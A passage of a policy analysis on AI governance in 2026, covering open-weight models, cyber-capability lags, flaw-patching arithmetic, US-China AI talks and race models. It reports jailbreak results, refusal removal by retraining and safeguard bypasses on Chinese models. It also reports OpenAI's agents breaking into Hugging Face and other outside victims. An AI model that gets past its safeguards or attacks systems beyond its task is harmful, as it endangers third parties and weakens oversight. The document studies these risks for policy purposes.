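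Europe's weakness in frontier AI also has causes that predate the AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed regulation, including the Act, but also expensive energy, scarce venture capital and a divided market. Repealing the Act would not fix the energy, capital or market problems.

The objection may become more persuasive as training gets cheaper and the 10²⁵ threshold starts to cover European start-ups that have no compliance department. The Code already allows simpler procedures for smaller companies. The Commission could also raise the threshold, but it would then have to find and designate more of the efficient models, such as R1, one by one.

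## Open-weight models and how long a restriction protects

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, change them and run the model on their own computers. Measures like vetted access to Mythos and the export order against Claude Fable 5 would not work on R1, because both depended on Anthropic holding the only copies of its models.

### What publication gives up and what it gains

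The developer of an open-weight model can't check who uses it, screen their requests or recall it after discovering a danger. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove the refusals with further training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats its jailbreak tests as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse such a model.

Open-weight models also have benefits. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that users can run an open model privately, adapt it and rely on it, because no provider can alter or withdraw it. That reliability would matter to customers who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. Outside researchers can also study an open model's internal workings, which some of the institute's safety research requires. Open models are often cheaper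 too. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open models also make users less dependent on a few firms. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

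### The 2024 recommendation to monitor

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked for the study. The agency looked at marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out permanently. It valued open models because they let smaller companies and researchers take part, and let people use AI without handing their data to a developer. It wanted the government to collect evidence, judge it against indicators of risk, and be ready to restrict future models if the evidence justified it.

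President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but in his own AI Action Plan he encouraged open models and directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones. Pressure for restrictions grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cited the New York Times.

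On 4 August the White House told American companies that its new testing framework would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A senior official had said in July that further action was possible, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*. So the government still monitors open models, as the 2024 study advised, but it doesn't seem to have published a threshold for further action.

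### How far behind open models are

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. It compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

That test favors open models. The index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, compared with 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the test could count Kimi K2.6 as having caught up. If catching up required a higher score, the average lag would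 be six months.

The true gap between open and closed models may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private tests could exaggerate it if outside companies host the open models badly.

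UK AISI compared the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

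The network result is weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and because a model may stall either from failing to hack the next machine or from losing track of a long plan. The testers did little to maximize the open models' performance, so they may have slightly underestimated these models. The study also could not show how soon open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

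Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, gave an early answer in August, but testers disagree about what the answer is.

| Source and date | Open model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months in general ability, or 6 by the stricter test |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months in cyber |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months in cyber, 6 in general ability |
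| NIST, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months in cyber |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in cyber |

The NIST figure comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The same article reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 simulated attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

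Much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different skills. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 percent to 83.8) but trailed it at building exploits (54.4 percent to 78.0). A government that wants to know how long a restriction will protect it should therefore measure the lag in the specific ability it is restricting.

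### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests and the American models with 8 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

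The press release was easy to distrust. It described a contest between American and "adversary AI", and in it Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". It also said that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that this model was the small GPT-5-mini. CAISI had chosen it because the two performed similarly. That is a fair way to compare costs, but the result is weak evidence about American models in general. In the 2026 British tests, on tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

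The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is more balanced. CAISI found that the model resisted every publicly known hijacking method the testers tried and refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused to help in ten exploit-writing tasks that had no malicious framing, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI ran the published weights on its own servers, so it did not test any extra screening on Z.ai's service. This is the right test for an open model because an attacker would also run the weights independently of Z.ai.

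The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 found a larger gap. K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It took full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the leading models. However, it finished the whole network attack once in ten runs.

The testers gave every model the same number of tokens in these comparisons, but attackers are limited by money. For the $85 that one run with Opus cost, an attacker could pay for about 71 runs with V4-Pro, and the extra attempts would help if V4-Pro succeeds even occasionally.

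CAISI has also published at least three assessments of Chinese models since June, including one of GLM-5.3 in September, while keeping its assessments of American models internal. The findings may all be correct, but readers learn only about the weaknesses of Chinese models.

### What a few months are worth

The lag between closed models and equally capable open ones limits how long a restriction on a closed model can protect anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that approved defenders use a restricted model to find 100 flaws, and each month they patch 20 percent of those that remain. That leaves 80 after one month, 64 after two, and 100 × 0.8ᵗ after *t* months. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, about 41 flaws remain for attackers to find, compared with about 21 if it appears after seven.

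| Share of remaining flaws patched each month | Left after 2 weeks | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 95 | 66 | 48 | 35 |
| 20 percent | 89 | 41 | 21 | 11 |
| 40 percent | 77 | 13 | 3 | 1 |

In this example, raising the patching speed from 20 to 40 percent gives more protection than extending the lead from four months to seven. A government may therefore protect more by funding maintainers than by prolonging the restriction.

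Each extra month of restriction also protects less than the one before. If 20 percent of the remaining flaws are patched each month, the first month of restriction keeps 100 unpatched flaws out of attackers' reach, the fifth month 41 and the eighth only 21. The burden on researchers and companies without access doesn't fall in the same way.

Patching speeds vary widely. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Four months is plenty for a team that fast. By late May, about six weeks after Mythos was announced, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. That would be roughly 10 percent a month if they had known about all 530 from the start. The reports came in gradually, so the true rate was probably higher,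 but many projects would still have had serious flaws left when GLM-5.3 arrived.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it counts a flaw as harmless once someone has written a patch. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and Anthropic found that frontier models can now use the fix to develop an exploit. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for Firefox fixes that users had not yet received, at about $1,000 each. Hospitals and small firms that install updates late may therefore be in more danger after a wave of patches than before it.

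### When a restriction should end

Once anyone can download a model that is just as good at attacking software, withholding a closed model no longer keeps that ability from attackers. It mainly deprives defenders who would have used the model. An indefinite restriction therefore eventually fails the first two steps of the proportionality test, which require that the danger be real and the restriction effective.

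It is harder to tell when that point has come. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, similar models had "now arrived". If so, Project Glasswing's head start on that model is over. But Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months implies that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind. Neither finding would justify opening access to Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which are more capable.

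A sensible rule would set an expiry date for each model's restriction, perhaps six months after defenders first get access. The developer or government could renew the restriction by showing that no public model matched the restricted ability. Less burdensome controls could last longer. For example, closing abusive users' accounts still stops some criminals who can't run an open model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. They may, however, find a company willing to host it.

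### Whether restrictions help Chinese developers

Critics argue that restrictions on American models drive customers to Chinese ones. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described new doubts about the reliability of American AI after the shutdown. In July, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported growing business interest in open alternatives.

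Interest is weaker evidence than actual switching, though. Chinese models were also spreading before the restrictions, which may have added to the trend but can't have started it. Cybernews reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation that autumn. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes the Chinese lead in open models largely to price.

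Supporters of restrictions reply that the time gained is valuable. The Firefox repairs and Kimi K3's failure to take control in any of the exploit tasks support this view. Restrictions may also lengthen the lag, because a rival can't easily train its model on the answers of a model it can't use. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 by training on its answers. If he is right, public access to American models helps open-weight models catch up.

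Open models also help defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also includes a critic's reply that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Both camps have a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and plan to list on the stock market, pressed for limits on Chinese rivals. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the limits. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", according to The Decoder.

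The critics' argument is strongest against broad measures like the Fable 5 order, which took away a model that businesses used for ordinary work. It is much weaker against withholding only the most advanced hacking functions, because few customers need them and most can keep using the rest of the model.

### Ways to publish weights more carefully

On 14 August, Z.ai announced a staged release of GLM-5.3. It would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model and the company strengthened its safeguards. A news report by Baptista and Chen quoted praise for this as a sign that Chinese risk management was maturing. But two weeks is very little time for defenders, who would patch only 11 of 100 flaws at the illustrative rate of 20 percent a month. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after releasing the weights, and Fasano and colleagues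 later used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. That result comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Irregular also tested the model on offensive tasks and found that it refused none of them.

A longer delay would give more time to prepare. Meta comes close to this by keeping its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed while publishing the weights of Muse Spark Open, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported in October. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. In return, antitrust law would let them cooperate on security. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) similarly calls for safer American open models to be a national priority. Better American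 models would give businesses an alternative to Chinese ones, but they would not stop a criminal from choosing the least safe model available.

Testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can undo their release, and Kimi K3 shows that such testing is feasible. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments' institutes published their assessment on 23 July, but they would have had no power to delay the release if the result had been alarming. A full test would also start by removing the model's refusals, as an attacker would, but CAISI did not do this with GLM-5.2.

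Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AISI tried this in 2025 by filtering text on biological threats out of small models' training data. The filtered models resisted extensive retraining on the missing material and did about as well as before on other subjects, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering is less promising for hacking, which draws on general programming skill, though a developer could still leave out specialised hacking practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and its score for exploiting them more than doubled.

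The remaining option is to complete the 2024 plan by adding a trigger. The government would announce in advance which test result leads to stricter rules, such as a mandatory delay before publishing weights. The trigger should depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of the best open model already available.

An American trigger would bind American developers, but the most capable open models are mostly Chinese, and only an agreement with Beijing could commit Chinese developers to the same delay. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls could, for example, bar American cloud companies from hosting a dangerous model. That would make the model less convenient to use, but an attacker with his own servers could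 still run it.

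## The US-China dialogue and limits between rivals

The United States and Europe can use their laws to keep a Chinese model off their own markets, but they cannot make its developer delay a release in China without an agreement with Beijing. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments took a small step towards one by agreeing to keep talking about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

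### Two accounts of one agreement

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American list appears in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

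| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

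The accounts agree on all practical points. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes Beijing's remark about the wording, which politely avoids adopting Trump's term. The governments differ more on the purpose of the talks. A Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

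Neither list defines an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led it in the 2024 AI talks. Trade negotiators meet often and have both presidents' attention, which may keep the talks going, but AI safety could also become something to bargain with. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November and that two Chinese ministries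 objected. The presidents still met in Shenzhen three days after the restriction.

### What happened in November

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

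No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Under Bessent's wording, an officer who approved a machine's list of targets in ten seconds would count as "involved". President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, which both governments put in writing, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

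The dialogue was supposed to be a separate meeting, which the two sides had set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. By early December neither government seems to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place, and no result is known. Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

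### The race argument

People who oppose slowing down for safety often rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The first country to build the strongest systems gains a lasting advantage.
2. Safeguards slow development.
3. Rivals will not slow down, whatever the leader does.

If all three are true, a country that adds safeguards gives its rival a lasting advantage. The argument needs all of them.

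The best argument for the first premise is that AI can help with AI research. If a better model shortens the work on its successor, a lead of a few months could grow into years. The evidence so far is against this, since Chinese open models have stayed within months of the American frontier. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The American lead in hardware may last longer. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If chips matter more than being first with any particular model, a few weeks of testing put little of the American lead at risk.

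The second premise is true of some safeguards, but the delays range from 13 days for GPT-5.6 to the year or more that a laboratory trial like the one on biology novices would take. Monitoring also uses computing power and engineers' time that could have gone into the next model.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. Even a government that would prefer a slower pace has reason to keep going if it can't check what its rival is doing. But Beijing does accept delays for aims it cares about. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, though mainly to control political content.

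Leaders can also be badly wrong about a rival's speed. In the 1960 election, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have only a handful of intercontinental missiles. And the belief that a rival won't slow down can be self-fulfilling. When an American president announces that he will not slow down, Chinese officials can use that as an excuse not to slow down either.

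### Safeguards that make a country stronger

Some safeguards, such as strict security, protect a country's lead over its rivals. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union so much information that its first bomb was close to a copy of an American one, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Strict security slows engineers down, but by far less than that.

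Accidents also weaken a country. The victims of OpenAI's agents included an American company and a government agency in Australia, a close ally. The next such accident could hit a rival. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warned that a malfunction could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. Better monitoring would reduce that danger and let the government that has to explain the accident do so quickly.

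The argument that safeguards add to national strength by earning foreign trust is harder to make. Foreign banks and hospitals will prefer a supplier whose models don't leak data or attack strangers. But the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which the government imposed in the name of safety, probably damaged foreign trust in American models more than any other event in 2026. So the argument is convincing for security and monitoring, but much weaker for sudden restrictions on customers.

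### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) model the race mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

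A team gets 1 if it wins and the AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If the rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1, and the team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1, Team A has a capability of 0.6 and Team B has 0.5, and both know this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.4, its progress is 0.2. B can then overtake it with any safety level below 0.3, and will, because B prefers an almost 30 percent chance of success to none. A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.1, where its progress is 0.5 and B can't overtake it even with no safety. A then wins, with a 90 percent chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader can't be overtaken is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

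Now suppose that neither team knows either capability, even its own, and that *μ* = 1. At equal safety levels, each team wins half the time, so a small increase in safety, *δ*, raises a team's expected payoff by *δ*/2. It also lowers the team's chance of winning by *δ*, which reduces its expected payoff by *δ* × *s*. The two effects balance at *s* = 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

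When capabilities are known, the risk depends on the gap between them. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are one-third apart on average, so at *e* = 1 the average safety level is also one-third. The same method gives the figures for lower enmity.

| | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Average chance of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

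Knowledge raises the danger on average because teams that know they are close cut safety to almost nothing. But it can also lower the danger. If A's lead were 0.6, its safety level would be 0.6 and the risk 40 percent, which is lower than when nobody knows. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams and more enmity increase the danger, especially when cutting safety affects the outcome more than skill does.

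These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, which is false of safeguards that prevent theft. Others are that the winner takes everything, so second place has no value and the loser can't catch up later, and that a disaster hurts the loser as much as the winner. The teams are also assumed to choose only once and to be unable to make binding agreements or sabotage each other. Finally, the results compare accurate knowledge with complete ignorance, while real governments often hold exaggerated beliefs, as with the missile gap. Accurate information would probably have made that race safer.

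### Openness about safeguards

In this model, the teams learn each other's capability. Openness about safety levels works differently. Suppose both teams in the example, with *e* = 1 and capabilities unknown, agree to full safety. Each still wins half the time, but the AI now always works, so each team's expected value is 0.5. Without the agreement, the AI works only half the time, so each team's expected value is 0.25.

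Either team could cheat. If the other keeps its promise, a team does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.82, which lets it win two-thirds of the time and gives it an expected value of 0.54. The agreement therefore needs a way to check compliance, but a team gains so little by cheating that the checks can be quite poor. If discovery returns both teams to the uncooperative outcome before the race ends, about a 15 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. The real figure could be very different, but the example shows why imperfect verification may still be worth having.

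This suggests that governments should share some kinds of information more freely than others. A description of how a company monitors its agents, or protects its weights from insiders, helps a rival copy the precaution and reveals fairly little about who is ahead. A private forecast of when the next model will arrive would show who is ahead. The two kinds of information can't be separated completely, because some test results, like Astra's in the British supply-chain simulation, reflect both restraint and skill.

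### What rivals could verify

Compute is the most physical thing to check. Frontier training takes many thousands of specialised chips, and satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's training records, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. In principle, they could confirm that nobody had broken a limit, and they wouldn't need to take the model away to do it.

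Using chips to verify a limit on training compute is still at the research stage. It would require trusted chips, a record of who owns them and inspectors whom both countries would admit, and no agreement between Washington and Beijing provides for any of these. American chip restrictions also give China a reason to build its own chips, which may lack the features needed for verification. And a limit on training compute would miss efficient models like DeepSeek's R1.

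Incident notices have a longer history. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such promises are easiest to trust when the other side could find out anyway. The Soviet Union acknowledged the 1986 Chernobyl disaster only after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Similarly, Hugging Face detected its intruders before OpenAI did, so a developer that hides an attack on an outsider risks exposure. An escape that stays inside the developer's network is much easier to hide.

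The two governments have agreed on an AI channel but have not published any rules for it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met Chan's threshold.

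Triolo also pointed out that each country first needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report incidents. The United States has only state laws with narrow definitions and voluntary federal practices, so Washington may never hear of an incident and can't reliably warn Beijing. The other government also has to be willing to take the call. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

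Shared test methods are technically the most advanced of the three. The British and American institutes already share tests, and a Chinese institute could start now with Britain's free software and harmless versions of such tests. Politically, the US and China have made little progress beyond Bessent's statement that he expected an exchange. Access would also be unequal. American testers can download China's open-weight models, but Chinese testers would need permission to examine unreleased models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the US government would surely refuse. Each side could still test its own models with a common method and exchange summaries, although neither could easily tell whether the other had picked its best results.

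### Proposals to slow down, and the replies

On 12 September, two weeks before the Washington summit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Amodei was concerned that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he wrote "is starting to happen across the industry". If that is right, people will have less time to respond between a warning sign and the arrival of a much more capable model. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. A letter from AI company staff, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the same subject. Employees are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, though outsiders can't check what they have seen.

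Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who don't slow development by themselves. Coordination within the industry could run into antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel. It would also benefit companies that are already ahead. Cooperation between countries depends on governments whose dialogue so far provides for talks and alerts but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

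Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect restraint to come from fear instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that no great power would let a rival approach a decisive lead in AI, because the rival would then either dominate it or lose control of the system. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state has reason not to make a sudden bid for dominance. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and building more chips at home.

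One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a dangerous advance in AI, unlike a missile launch, might look like an ordinary training run, so a state could attack too early or too late. Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. The theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* requires rivals to know a good deal about each other's capabilities, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model that knowledge raises the danger. The two differ because a losing team in the race model can only speed up, while in *Superintelligence Strategy* it can stop the leader. Neither work shows which a frightened government would choose.

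Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since written about the danger of losing control of AI. In an essay on 22 November, he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, VOA reported. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

The day after Xi's visit, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He argued that the United States was a year or more ahead in AI and should not share that lead. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, and promised to block rules that would destroy its potential.

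A slower pace would delay real benefits, such as medicines and security repairs, along with the dangers. But a large lead is a poor reason to reject safeguards. A country that is a year ahead could spend a month testing a model and still be eleven months in front, whereas one only weeks ahead might lose its place by pausing. If Trump is wrong about the lead, and it is closer to the few months that most testers measure for Chinese open models, his refusal is easier to understand, but so is the danger that both countries will cut corners on safety. The incident channel he agreed to in September would be useful in either case, because warning Beijing about an escaped agent doesn't require any American company to slow down.
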